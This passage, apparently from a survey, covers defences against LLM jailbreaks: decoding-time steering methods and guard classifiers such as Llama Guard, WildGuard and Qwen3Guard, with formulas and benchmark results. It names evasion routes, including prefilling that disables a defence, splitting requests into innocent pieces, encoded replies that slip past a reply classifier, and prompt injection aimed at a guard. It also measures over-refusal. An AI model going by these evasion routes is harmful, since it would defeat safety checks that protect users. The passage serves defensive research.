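Here z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits of the target, the small expert and the small base model, and β is the strength. This is the DExperts formula with the small base model as the anti-expert. In *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) call this family contrastive decoding.

SafeDecoding adds a difference between probabilities, and SecDecoding adds a difference between logits. As in DExperts, adding β times a logit difference multiplies each token's probability by a ratio raised to the power β. This follows from the exponentials in softmax:

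$$\tilde{p}(x) \;\propto\; e^{z(x)}\left(\frac{e^{z^{+}(x)}}{e^{z^{-}(x)}}\right)^{\beta} \;\propto\; p(x)\left(\frac{p^{+}(x)}{p^{-}(x)}\right)^{\beta}$$

The last step works because each model's probabilities are the exponentials of its logits multiplied by a factor that is the same for every token. Rescaling the new probabilities to add up to 1 removes these factors. The new probabilities are never negative, unlike SafeDecoding's scores, which can be negative when α is above 1.

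The two rules differ most for unlikely tokens. Suppose a jailbreak largely works on the small expert too:

| Token | Target | Small base model | Small expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Sorry | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.05 |

Adding three times the difference in probabilities gives "Sure" 0.90 + 3 × (0.80 − 0.90) = 0.60 and "Sorry" 0.01 + 3 × (0.05 − 0.001) = 0.157, so the target complies. Adding three times the difference in logits (β = 3) instead gives "Sure" 0.90 × (0.80/0.90)³ = 0.63 and "Sorry" 0.01 × 50³ = 1,250 before rescaling. After rescaling, "Sorry" has 99.9% of the two tokens' combined probability, so the target refuses, although the expert on its own would have complied.

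Wang, Liu and colleagues found that this situation is common. They fine-tuned three models on harmful requests paired with safe replies, and attacked the models before and after fine-tuning. Even when a fine-tuned model still complied, the probability of refusal tokens over the first five steps had risen. Mixing logits can turn such a small rise into a refusal.

It would do the same on a harmless question that made the expert slightly nervous, so SecDecoding does not keep β fixed. At step t of the reply, with the paper's settings, it is:

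$$\beta_t = 10\,\left(1 - e^{-10\,d_t}\right)e^{-0.05\,(t-1)}$$

The quantity d measures how much the two small models differ in the probabilities they give to refusal words. The software adds up the absolute differences for every word on a fixed list to which at least one of the models gives a non-negligible probability. If "Sorry" is the only such word in the example above, d is 0.049 and β at the first token is 3.9. If the expert had raised the probability of "Sorry" only from 0.001 to 0.002, β would be about 0.1 and the defence would have almost no effect.

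The strength therefore increases very steeply, and a rise from 0.1% to 5% in the expert's probability of refusing is enough to produce a refusal. The method depends on the expert staying close to its base model on harmless requests. To encourage this, Wang, Liu and colleagues added 18 ordinary questions, with the model's own answers, to the 36 harmful prompts in the training set.

The last factor in the formula halves the strength about every 14 tokens, so SecDecoding fades out gradually, whereas SafeDecoding stops after two tokens. Another experiment in the paper supports continuing past two tokens. The researchers made replies to 100 real-world jailbreaks begin with particular words. On Vicuna, starting with "I am" lowered the attack success rate only from 85% to 80%, while starting with "I'm" lowered it to 38%.

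SecDecoding returns to normal decoding when β becomes negligible, which also happens when neither small model gives any refusal word a noticeable probability. This could make it vulnerable to prefilling. After "Sure, here is", a small expert with shallow safety alignment might give refusal words almost no probability, which would turn the defence off.

The main tests ran seven attacks, including GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and DeepInception, against four target models. The small models had 1 or 1.5 billion parameters. The table gives the average attack success rate in per cent, measured by refusal-word matching.

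| Target | No defence | SafeDecoding | SecDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 68 | 13 | 1 |
| Qwen2-72B, uncensored | 88 | 79 | 8 |
| Llama 3 8B, uncensored | 63 | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3 70B, uncensored | 90 | 71 | 12 |

SafeDecoding fails on the two largest targets, much as it did on Dolphin. SecDecoding does not need a refusal to be among the target's top tokens, because a large enough ratio can raise the probability of a token far down the list. SafeDecoding did match SecDecoding on the uncensored Llama 3 8B, but it reduced helpfulness much more.

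These figures need some caution because they rely on word matching alone, without a second judge to assess harm. SecDecoding's worst results were 28% on Qwen2-72B against DeepInception and 26% on Llama 3 70B against ReNeLLM, an attack that nests requests inside other tasks.

SecDecoding can also use its small expert to draft tokens for speculative sampling. The pseudocode for this version adds the safety signal to the probabilities, but the main method adds it to the logits. As the example shows, the two approaches can give opposite answers, so anyone rebuilding the system would have to check which one produced the results.

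### An expert with a different vocabulary

Companies often fine-tune open-weight models for fields such as medicine or finance, which can weaken their safety training. The best available safe model may come from another family and use a different vocabulary. Token number 500 then stands for different text in the two models, and a word that is a single token in one may be two or three in the other.

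SecDecoding can also use small models whose tokens differ from the target's. It turns each of the small models' tokens into text, splits the text into the target's tokens and shares the probability among them. With a small Llama 3 model steering Qwen2-7B, attack success rates stayed between 0% and 9%. Wang, Liu and colleagues warn that two model families may prefer different refusals, so the small models' signal can lower the probability of the target's own refusal words.

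Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *ALIGNBEAM*, made translation the centre of their method. Their expert is Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an ordinary safety-trained chat model that needs no further training. For each of the first few tokens, usually six, the software does the following:

1. It takes the expert's 50 most likely next tokens and turns each into text.
2. It encodes each piece of text with the target's vocabulary.
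3. If the result is a single token, the software gives it the score αp′ + (1 − α)p, where p′ is the expert's probability and p is the target's. The default α is 0.5.
4. If the result is several tokens, it drops the candidate. This happens to about 12% of the expert's tokens when the two models come from different families.
5. It rescales the scores to add up to 1.

The paper's title refers to logit mixing, but the method averages probabilities. Unlike SafeDecoding, it takes candidates only from the expert's list, so a refusal is available even if the target's own list would not include one. The target's preferred word is available only if it is among the top 50 candidates of the expert, a general model with 3 billion parameters. This restriction matters little for the opening of a reply, but it could seriously damage a medical answer if the software applied it throughout.

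An equal mixture can still give a refusal and a compliant opening similar scores. If the expert gives "Sorry" 0.80 and "Sure" 0.05, and the target gives them 0.02 and 0.60, the scores before rescaling are 0.41 and 0.325. ALIGNBEAM therefore takes the three best first tokens, extends each with the mixture for five more tokens, and has the target finish all three replies alone. A small judge then rates each reply for harm from 1 to 5, and the software returns the one with the lowest rating if that rating is 2.5 or lower.

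The judge is the same Qwen model as the expert. In an experiment with a single continuation and no judge, the system refused harmful requests at least as often as the full system did, and it refused 6.4 percentage points more of the prompts in a test of over-refusal. The judge's main effect is apparently to keep an overcautious expert from refusing harmless requests.

Chawla and colleagues tested three specialist models (medical, financial and mathematical) and two base models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They measured refusals by matching responses against 22 phrases. The average refusal rate rose from 38.1% to 91.5% on AdvBench and from 25.9% to 76.4% on the standard part of HarmBench, another set of harmful requests.

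Those are mostly plain harmful requests, so the results show that ALIGNBEAM can restore lost safety training, but they provide much less evidence about jailbreaks. On WildJailbreak, which contains longer adversarial prompts, the refusal rate rose only from 19.5% to 21.0%. The average share of replies that a model judge rated safe also rose only slightly, from about 27% to 31%. The financial model did slightly worse with ALIGNBEAM on both measures. Chawla and colleagues attribute the weak result to harm that appears after the steered opening. The expert may also fail to recognise these jailbreaks, and the experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations. The researchers tested no adaptive attacks or multi-turn conversations.

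Steering three tokens achieved most of the gain on Llama-3.1-8B, raising its refusal rate on AdvBench from 30.4% to 92.7%. The mathematical model needed 20. With six, it began with a refusal but then gave the harmful answer, as Guanaco did under SafeDecoding.

### Shifting the model before it chooses

Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEINFER*, tried to make the target itself more inclined to refuse before adjusting its probabilities. The first stage works on hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model passes from layer to layer as it processes text. The researchers give the model prompts that contain several harmful questions with safe answers. They record the output of certain attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens), average it over the prompts and add the averages together into a single vector, v. When a user's request arrives, the software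 adds a multiple of this vector to the hidden state h at one layer:

$$h' = h + \gamma v$$

The second stage uses an anti-expert, which is a model with the same architecture as the target, fine-tuned on harmful questions with harmful answers. For each token, the software takes whichever probability is higher, the shifted target's or the anti-expert's, and rescales the results to add up to 1. It then subtracts a multiple λ of this combined distribution, C, from the shifted target's probabilities:

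$$P(x) = p(x) - \lambda\,C(x)$$

Suppose that the shifted target gives "Sure" 0.55 and "Sorry" 0.45, while the anti-expert gives them 0.95 and 0.05. Taking the higher value for each token gives 0.95 and 0.45, which rescale to 0.68 and 0.32. With λ at 0.5, "Sure" drops to 0.21 and "Sorry" to 0.29, so "Sorry" becomes the more likely token. Tokens to which the anti-expert gives high probability lose more than those to which only the target does, so the method can remove harmful tendencies without discarding everything the target would normally write.

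On direct harmful questions from AdvBench, the attack success rate fell from 20.0% to 2.7% for Llama 2, from 38.8% to 6.5% for Vicuna and from 41.9% to 7.9% for Falcon. Mistral's rate started at 65.0% and fell only to 21.5%. The method also worked less well on Mistral when Banerjee and colleagues used prompts that ask for the answer as a set of instructions, a format that often gets round safety training. Mistral's rate fell from 57.6% to 46.3%, while Llama 2's fell from 86.9% to 16.6%.

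Most of the benefit comes from the subtraction. On Llama 2, the subtraction alone reduced the AdvBench rate to 1.9%, lower than with both stages. The hidden-state shift alone left it at 14.6%, and on questions about technology it made Llama 2 slightly less safe. Combining the stages helped on most of the other question sets, but usually by only a few points. The subtraction also requires the operator to create and store a deliberately harmful model, which the other methods don't require.

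### Getting the signal from the target alone

Some defences avoid a second model by running the same model twice with different prompts and comparing the outputs. ROSE, one of the methods in the survey by Wang, Xu and colleagues, contrasts the model's logits under a pair of opposite prompts, and Self-CD compares its probabilities with and without a safety instruction. Both still need a second pass at each step.

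Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment-Enhanced Decoding*, had an early version of this idea. Their method compares the target's logits with those it produces when it sees only its reply so far, without the user's prompt. The weight on each set depends on how undecided the model seems. Liu, Zhou and colleagues noticed that under a jailbreak, top-p sampling keeps more candidate tokens than usual, because openings such as "Sure" and "Sorry" compete. They divide the number of candidates by the largest number seen on harmless prompts, S, and call the result the Competitive Index, I. The two sets of logits are then combined as follows, where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and b is a constant:

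$$z_{\text{new}} = (1-c)\,z_{\text{full}} + c\,z_{\text{reply}}, \qquad c = \sigma\bigl(S\,(I_{\text{full}} - I_{\text{reply}} - b)\bigr)$$

Suppose S is 10 and b is 0.5. If a jailbreak produces 25 candidates with the prompt and 12 without it, c is σ(8), or more than 0.999, and the software practically ignores the prompt. If a harmless question produces 3 candidates with the prompt and 12 without it, c is σ(−14), which is close to zero, and nothing changes.

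Liu, Zhou and colleagues describe the logits without the prompt as the model's evaluation of its own reply. That description seems generous, because at the first token the model's only input is the word "Assistant:" and there is no reply to evaluate. The benefit may come simply from hiding the jailbreak. If the reply has already turned harmful, the model's tendency to continue it would weaken the defence.

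The method adjusts the first 30 tokens. Vicuna's rejection rate, measured by matching refusal phrases, rose from 60.0% to 93.6% for GCG and from 45.5% to 76.3% for AutoDAN. The phrase list is very broad and includes "As a" and "it's important to note that", so the true rates are probably lower. Gemma rejected only 34.0% of AutoDAN prompts, up from 22.0%, likely because the index exceeded twice the threshold in only 1% of its AutoDAN cases, compared with about 83% for Vicuna. The method cannot detect a jailbreak that makes the model confident in a harmful answer.

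LightDefense, by Yang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LightDefense*, dispenses with the second pass for each token. The researchers took 26 harmful prompts in 13 categories, each with one refusal and one harmful reply. They averaged the token probabilities over the first few positions of the refusals and did the same for the harmful replies. Subtracting the second average from the first gives a fixed score D for every token in the vocabulary, positive for words like "sorry" and negative for words like "sure". For the first three tokens of a reply, the software takes the target's top four tokens and the four with the highest D, and computes:

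$$P(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(p(x) + \alpha D(x)\bigr)$$

LightDefense adds probabilities, so Yang, Peng and colleagues are mistaken when they write that this is equivalent to multiplying p by a ratio of probabilities raised to the power α. That is the rule for adding logits.

D is the same for every request, so only α provides information about whether a particular request is harmful. The software makes several variations of the prompt, generates a reply to each and measures how similar the replies are. The uncertainty score U is 1 minus the average similarity. If U is above 0.6, α is 0 and the model answers as usual. Otherwise α is 4e^(0.6 − U), which ranges from 4 to about 7.3.

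The strength therefore jumps from 0 to 4 at the threshold and varies relatively little after that, so the method works much like an on-off detector. Removing the uncertainty test and keeping α fixed reduced the share of harmless XSTest prompts that Vicuna answered from 96.2% to 62.2%.

Yang, Peng and colleagues report a correlation of −0.86 between uncertainty and harmfulness, as rated by Google's Perspective API, and suggest that harmful requests use more specific language. The link between low uncertainty and harm is surprising, because a harmless question with one obvious answer, such as what the capital of France is, should also produce very similar replies. The XSTest result suggests that the method rarely mistakes that test's harmless prompts for harmful ones, but a test on short factual questions would be more informative.

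With LightDefense, the attack success rate on Vicuna, measured by refusal-word matching, was 0% for GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and DeepInception and 2% for SAP30. Without a defence, the rates were between 83% and 100%. All five attacks also failed on Llama 2 with LightDefense. The paper describes GCG as an adaptive attack, but the researchers generated the prompts against the target models, not against LightDefense.

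Two newer methods look for the signal inside the target. Song, Xie and Yin (2026), in *AISA*, read the outputs of 16 attention heads just before the reply begins. A simple classifier on each head estimates the probability that the prompt is harmful, and the average of the 16 estimates is a risk score, q. Below a low threshold, the model answers normally. Above a high one, the software forces a standard refusal and ends the reply. In between, it changes the logits to:

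$$\tilde{z} = z + \lambda(q)\,(z_{\text{safe}} - z)$$

Here z_safe favours the words of a refusal, and λ grows with the risk. Song, Xie and Yin argue that this works even on models with little safety training, because such models still recognise harmful requests. They gave harmful requests to an uncensored Llama 3.1 8B and rated over 45% of its replies as refusals or only slightly helpful.

AISA makes its assessment before the first token, so it could miss a reply that becomes harmful later. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) describes a method that reads internal signals while the model is writing. The method relies on the finding that these signals persist even when a jailbreak succeeds.

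### What an operator has to supply

Methods that don't use a second model can still need data or tuning. Most of them replace the large expert model with a threshold that someone has to choose, and a threshold that suits one target model may not suit another.

| Method | Other models needed while running | Data | Main settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | One small expert | Safety training set for the expert | Match-ratio threshold, two strengths |
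| SecDecoding | Small base model and expert | 36 harmful and 18 harmless prompts | List of refusal words, strength, rate of fading |
| ALIGNBEAM | Expert, also used as judge | None beyond the expert's own training | Strength, number of steered tokens, judge's threshold |
| SafeInfer | Anti-expert | Safe examples and harmful question-answer pairs | Layer, two strengths |
| Alignment-Enhanced Decoding | None | Harmless prompts to set the baseline | Top-p value, constant b |
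| LightDefense | None | 26 harmful prompts with two replies each | Uncertainty threshold, strength |
| AISA | None | Several thousand labelled prompts | Two risk thresholds, strength |

All of these defences need the target model's next-token probabilities or logits during generation, which anyone running an open-weight model has. SafeInfer and AISA also need the model's internal activations, so they require changes deeper in the serving software.

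Wang, Liu and colleagues tried SecDecoding on a closed model, GPT-3.5, using the five token probabilities that its programming interface returns at each step. They report attack success rates of 0% or 1%. But most of the figures in their table of GPT-3.5 results, including those for the undefended model, are identical to the ones for Qwen2-7B. This looks like a copying error, so the experiment is not good evidence that five probabilities are enough for the defence to work.

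## The case for guard models

A guard model needs only the text of the prompt, the reply or both. If it classifies either as unsafe, the service shows a standard refusal instead of the target model's reply. Every decoding defence needs the target model's next-token probabilities, and several also need a second model that suits a particular target.

Supporters of guard models argue that, because a guard is separate from its target, one guard can protect any target, including a closed model that reveals no probabilities. An operator who moves to a new target can keep the old guard, and can retrain it against a new kind of jailbreak without changing the target. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DARWIN*, make this argument against defences that fine-tune the target, because fine-tuning can make a model less useful and the result does not carry over to other models. A guard can also apply a written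 policy, so a tutoring service for children and a company that tests computer security could use the same guard with different rules.

Guards also leave most replies unchanged. In *SoK*, Wang and colleagues argue that a guard can filter out jailbreaks while preserving the target's original output. A decoding defence can alter the wording of any reply, even one to a harmless question. However, when a guard blocks a harmless reply by mistake, the user loses the whole answer.

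An attack has to beat both the guard and the target. Suppose a set of jailbreak prompts draws a harmful reply from the target 40% of the time and passes the guard 10% of the time. If the two outcomes are independent, the attack succeeds 4% of the time. They probably aren't independent, because a disguise that works on one language model often works on another. At worst, every prompt that passes the guard also works on the target, and the success rate is 10%. But a very heavy disguise could confuse the target too, which would bring the rate below 4%.

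### How Llama Guard turns a policy into a verdict

Before guard models, developers could borrow tools for moderating online comments, such as Google's Perspective API and OpenAI's moderation service. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, objected that these tools had fixed policies, that outsiders could not fine-tune them, and that they did not distinguish what a user asks from what an assistant answers. The researchers, at Meta, built a guard from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. It is now mainly of historical interest, but later guards follow much the same steps:

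1. Write a taxonomy of hazards. Llama Guard has six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning. A guideline for each one draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable text. It might allow a discussion of theft, for example, but not help with committing one.
2. Collect and label examples. Inan and colleagues took opening prompts from a public collection of people's attempts to provoke an AI assistant. They used a Llama model to write both cooperative and refusing replies. Meta's red team, whose job is to look for ways to make models misbehave, then labelled each prompt and each reply separately.
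3. Fine-tune a language model on the labelled examples. Its input contains the guidelines, the conversation and an instruction to assess either the user or the assistant. It learns to write "safe" or "unsafe" and, if the text is unsafe, the codes of the categories it violates.

Prompts and replies need separate labels because a safe prompt can get an unsafe reply. In one example from the paper, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo.

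The guidelines are part of the input, so an operator can change the policy by editing text. To make the model follow the guidelines it receives, Inan and colleagues took some unsafe training examples, deleted the category each one violated from its guidelines and changed the correct answer to "safe". A model that ignored the guidelines would get these examples wrong.

The evidence that this works is modest. Inan and colleagues tested Llama Guard on 1,680 prompts that OpenAI had labelled under its own policy. They used AUPRC, which summarises a classifier's accuracy over all thresholds, where 1 is perfect. Llama Guard scored 0.837 with its original categories and 0.847 with OpenAI's. Adding descriptions and two to four examples per category raised the score to 0.872, compared with 0.856 for OpenAI's own service. Most of the score therefore came from what the guard had learned in training,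 and adding descriptions and examples helped more than changing the categories.

An operator whose policy is very different from the one the guard was trained on may have to fine-tune it again, but this takes less data than fine-tuning an ordinary model. On ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, Llama Guard needed 20% of the training data to match a plain Llama 2 model trained on all of it.

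Using a language model as the guard creates a new weakness, because the conversation is part of the guard's input. A user could include text meant to make the guard answer "safe". Inan and colleagues warn that such attacks, known as prompt injection, might alter or bypass Llama Guard.

### Choosing a threshold

The simplest way to use a guard is to let it write its verdict and read the first word. The operator gets more control by reading the probability of that word. Using the logits z of the two possible verdicts, the software can compute a risk score:

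$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}} + e^{z_{\text{safe}}}}$$

This is softmax applied to two tokens. If "unsafe" has a logit of 1 and "safe" has a logit of 2, the score is 0.27. With greedy decoding, the guard would output "safe" and the prompt would pass. An operator who blocks everything that scores above 0.2 would stop the prompt. ShieldGemma, Google's open guard, produces its verdict similarly, by comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

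Suppose a guard scores five harmful prompts at 0.98, 0.91, 0.55, 0.42 and 0.05, and five harmless ones at 0.61, 0.30, 0.08, 0.03 and 0.01. The results depend on the threshold:

| Threshold | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 3 | 0 | 100% | 40% | 57% |
| 0.50 | 2 | 1 | 75% | 60% | 67% |
| 0.20 | 1 | 2 | 67% | 80% | 73% |
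| 0.04 | 0 | 3 | 63% | 100% | 77% |

Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful prompts that the guard flags. F1, the usual score in papers on guards, is the harmonic mean of the two. Here F1 is highest at the lowest threshold, which few operators would choose because the guard then flags three of the five harmless prompts.

The example contains equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, but on most services harmful ones are rare. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a guard flags 90% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so about 92% of the requests it flags are harmless. A threshold that gives a good F1 score on a balanced test can therefore be far too low for a public chatbot.

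Qwen3Guard, a family of guards from Alibaba's Qwen Team, offers a simpler choice. The Qwen Team (2025), in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, added a third label, "controversial", for content that different policies could reasonably treat differently. Strict mode counts this content as unsafe, and loose mode counts it as safe. To find such cases in the training data, the team trained some models to flag more and others to flag less by varying the proportions of safe and unsafe examples. Examples on which the two kinds disagreed got the new label. (The report contradicts itself about which proportions make a model stricter.)

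The choice of mode can matter more than the choice of guard. On prompts from Aegis, a test set with a strict policy, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 91.4% in strict mode and 76.0% in loose mode. On OpenAI's more permissive set, the figures were 68.8% and 81.3%. Qwen3Guard's reported average of 90.0% for English prompts uses the better mode for each test set, which an operator could not do with real traffic. With either mode used throughout, the average is about 86%, slightly below the 87.0% of a rival guard, PolyGuard-Qwen.

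### WildGuard: disguised requests and refusals

Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) found in *WildGuard* that existing open guards handled direct requests reasonably well but often missed the same kinds of request inside a jailbreak. On their test set, Llama Guard 2 had an F1 of 85.6% for plain prompts and 46.1% for adversarial ones.

WildGuard's training data includes plain requests disguised with tactics collected from real conversations. Both harmful and harmless requests were disguised, because otherwise the guard could learn that any elaborate role-play is dangerous and block novelists as well as attackers. WildGuard had an F1 of 91.7% on plain prompts and 85.5% on adversarial ones. Without the disguised prompts in its training data, its F1 on adversarial prompts dropped to 77.1%.

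WildGuard classifies whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. An operator needs the refusal label to measure over-refusal by the target model, because a harm label doesn't distinguish a refusal from a harmless answer. If someone asks how to kill a Python process, a correct answer and "I can't provide instructions for acts of violence" are both harmless replies. WildGuard detected refusals with an F1 of 88.6%, compared with 66.3% for a list of refusal keywords.

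Rao and colleagues also tried WildGuard as a filter on Tulu 2, an open-weight chat model. WildGuard checked both prompts and replies, and the system refused if it judged either harmful. The attack success rate fell from 79.8% to 2.4%, while refusals of harmless adversarial prompts rose only from 0% to 0.4%. The test prompts came from WildJailbreak, which was made with the same tool that disguised WildGuard's training prompts, so the result shows what a guard can do against familiar kinds of attack.

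Disagreement over labels limits how accurate any guard can be. Three people labelled each item in WildGuard's test set, and Rao and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.72 for refusals but only 0.55 for harmful prompts and 0.50 for harmful replies. The researchers removed items without a majority and used the majority label for the rest, so a guard marked wrong may still agree with one of the three labellers.

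### Reasoning before the verdict

A guard that answers immediately has to decide difficult cases in one token. In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained guards to write a short analysis first. The analysis becomes part of the input for the verdict, so the guard can work out the purpose of a disguised request before classifying it.

The researchers trained Llama models in two stages. First, GPT-4o received prompts, replies and their correct labels, and wrote the reasoning that leads to each label. The researchers fine-tuned the Llama models on the results. They then had the fine-tuned models analyse each example several times and kept the examples on which the verdicts varied. In the second stage, they trained the models to prefer the analyses that reached the right verdict, giving more weight to examples where most attempts had been wrong.

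The 8-billion-parameter GuardReasoner had an average F1 of 84.1% at detecting harmful prompts, harmful replies and refusals. A guard trained on the same source data without reasoning scored 67.5%. That gap overstates the benefit of reasoning, because a guard trained without reasoning on only WildGuard's share of the data scored 78.9%, and WildGuard itself scored 82.0%. GuardReasoner therefore beat the best ordinary guard by about two percentage points, and it generates about 260 tokens per check, compared with about 17 for an ordinary guard.

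The written analysis can also help people find mistakes in the labels. Liu, Gao and colleagues showed three annotators GuardReasoner's reasoning in cases where its label differed from the original. After the labels were corrected, GuardReasoner's F1 on harmful prompts rose from 81.1% to 89.9%, while Llama Guard 3's rose only from 68.5% to 69.4%. The comparison is biased towards GuardReasoner because the annotators reviewed its apparent errors and saw its reasoning.

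Other reasoning guards change how the model learns to reason. *RSafe* (2025) uses reinforcement learning. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, object that a teacher model given the label in advance will only justify it. A guard trained on such text may learn to choose a label early and then justify that choice.

The guard model ARBITER writes the best case that a prompt is safe and, separately, the best case that it is unsafe, then compares the two and gives a verdict. If a user asks how to kill a Python process, the safe case would be that "process" is a computing term, while the unsafe case would have little basis except the word "kill". ARBITER is an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 trained on examples that the original model wrote itself, so the method doesn't need a larger teacher model.

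Islam and colleagues also changed how training counts errors. Ordinary fine-tuning averages the error over all output tokens, so in an output with 299 tokens of reasoning and formatting and one verdict token, the verdict makes up only 1/300 of the average. ARBITER's training averages the error within each part of the output and then adds the parts together, so a longer analysis doesn't reduce the verdict's weight. For unsafe prompts, the guard also lists the words that led to its decision. The researchers report that ARBITER outperformed both reasoning and ordinary guards on three test sets, with clear gains on data from outside its training set. However, it checks only prompts.

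YuFeng-XGuard, another reasoning guard from 2026, gives its verdict before its explanation. An operator can stop it after the verdict to avoid waiting for the explanation, but this order also means the explanation cannot improve the verdict. IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1 lets the operator turn its reasoning off.

### Checking the prompt, the reply or both

A guard can act at three points, and each gives it different text to work with.

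| Point of check | Text the guard can read | When it can stop harm | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The conversation up to the latest request | Before the target writes anything | Harm that appears only in the reply |
| Reply as it streams | The same, plus the reply so far | Partway through the reply | Text the user has already received |
| Finished reply | The same, plus the whole reply | Before the user receives anything | The user must wait for the whole reply |

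Checking the prompt saves the computation needed to generate a harmful reply, but the guard has to predict how the target model will respond. Wang and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with DrAttack, which splits a harmful request into pieces that look innocent separately. The guard may also block a suspicious prompt that the target would have handled well.

The Qwen Team suggests that the creators of test sets disagree about borderline prompts. Some allow them and trust the target model to answer safely, while others block them. This may explain why the team found that labels were less consistent across test sets for prompts than for replies.

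Using a guard model to check the finished reply has the most evidence behind it. The tiger example needs this check because there is nothing wrong with the question itself. The check should also help against prefilling attacks, because the guard can read the harmful text even when the attacker wrote its opening. The drawback is that the user has to wait longer before seeing anything.

Most chat services show replies as the model writes them. An ordinary guard can check a streaming reply by rereading it from the start at intervals, but the work grows quickly. Checking a 320-token reply every 32 tokens means reading 32 tokens, then 64, and so on up to 320, for a total of 1,760 tokens.

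The streaming version of Qwen3Guard reads each token once. It is a Qwen3 language model with two small classifiers attached to its last layer. One classifies the prompt once it ends, and the other classifies the reply after every token. The guard is still separate from the target model, so it needs the target's text but not its probabilities or internal activations.

Training the second classifier requires labels that mark where a reply becomes unsafe. People seldom agree on the exact token, so the Qwen Team automated the task:

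1. Several language models continue the reply from a given token, and the ordinary Qwen3Guard checks the completed replies. The token is a candidate if at least 85% of them are unsafe or controversial.
2. A larger model reads only the text up to that token and judges whether it is already unsafe.
3. The first token that meets both conditions marks the start of the harm. That token and all later ones get the original label of the whole reply.

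The second step is needed because of autoregressive consistency. An opening such as "Sure, here is" may lead to a harmful answer nearly every time, but it is not itself harmful. Without this step, the guard would learn to block the opening of ordinary helpful replies.

*NExT-Guard* (2026) proposes a streaming guard that needs no token-level labels and no training. In its tests, a reply counts as unsafe if the guard raises an alarm at any point, which makes false alarms more likely in longer replies. If each token had an independent 0.01% chance of a false alarm, a 1,000-token reply would have a 9.5% chance of at least one, though real errors are not independent. Qwen3Guard reduces this risk by raising an alarm only after two flagged tokens in a row.

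The Qwen Team asked people to mark the first unsafe sentence in 813 replies. Qwen3Guard's first alarm fell within that sentence about 86% of the time. Replies with a chain of thought were harder for the guard, which detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about two-thirds of 569 cases. Checking replies as they were generated reduced accuracy only slightly. On English replies, the 8-billion-parameter streaming version had an average F1 of 81.1%, compared with 83.9% for the version that reads the finished reply.

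Even if a guard model raises an alarm in the right sentence, the user may already have seen the important detail. A service can reduce this risk by displaying text a few dozen tokens behind the target model's output, which adds a short delay.

Checking prompts can catch attacks that checking replies would miss, and vice versa. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), from Anthropic, combines a classifier for prompts with a streaming classifier for replies. The reply classifier reads only the output, so an attacker might ask the target model to answer in a code that the classifier cannot interpret. The prompt classifier can block such requests.

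### Generating the training data

*Constitutional Classifiers* also changed the source of the training data. The developers start with a constitution, a written list of the kinds of content the system should block and allow. They use language models to generate many example prompts and replies from this list. They then vary the examples to cover more forms of attack, and add a large pool of harmless text to limit false alarms.

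Operators can change Llama Guard's policy by editing the guard's input, and the change takes effect immediately. With *Constitutional Classifiers*, the developers edit the constitution, generate new data and retrain the classifiers. This takes longer, but the classifiers learn the new rule from many examples instead of a line of instructions. Their quality then depends on how well the generated examples represent real requests.

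A fixed training set becomes outdated as attackers find new disguises. DARWIN-Guard, which Qi, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2026, learns from an automated attacker that keeps changing. The researchers started with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard and trained it for 20 more rounds. In each round, the attacker disguised prompts to make the current guard misclassify them, and the guard then trained on the results.

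Each round used 500 examples, so the guard saw 10,000 in all:

- 25 disguised harmful prompts and the same 25 without a disguise
- 225 disguised harmless prompts and the same 225 without a disguise

The harmful prompts came from WildJailbreak, and the harmless ones from OR-Bench, a collection that tests for over-refusal. The researchers used another language model to check that each disguised prompt still made the same request as the original, and discarded those that didn't. Each remaining prompt kept its original's label. The labels did not depend on the guard's verdicts, so its mistakes could not enter the training data through the labels.

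Qi, Wu and colleagues compared DARWIN-Guard with six other open guards on nine sets of harmful prompts. The table gives each guard's unsafe recall, which is the share of harmful prompts it flags. It shows the average over the nine sets and the result for JailbreakHub, a collection of jailbreaks that people have shared online.

| Guard | Average unsafe recall (%) | JailbreakHub (%) |
|---|---|---|
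| DARWIN-Guard | 95.0 | 95.2 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 89.0 | 80.8 |
| Qwen3Guard | 84.7 | 80.4 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 | 81.8 | 74.8 |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 | 80.7 | 77.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 69.5 | 31.2 |
| ShieldGemma | 54.0 | 33.2 |

Some competing models may do better in other configurations. The researchers turned off Granite Guardian's reasoning, and their instructions to Qwen3Guard offered only "safe" and "unsafe", without the "controversial" label it was trained to use.

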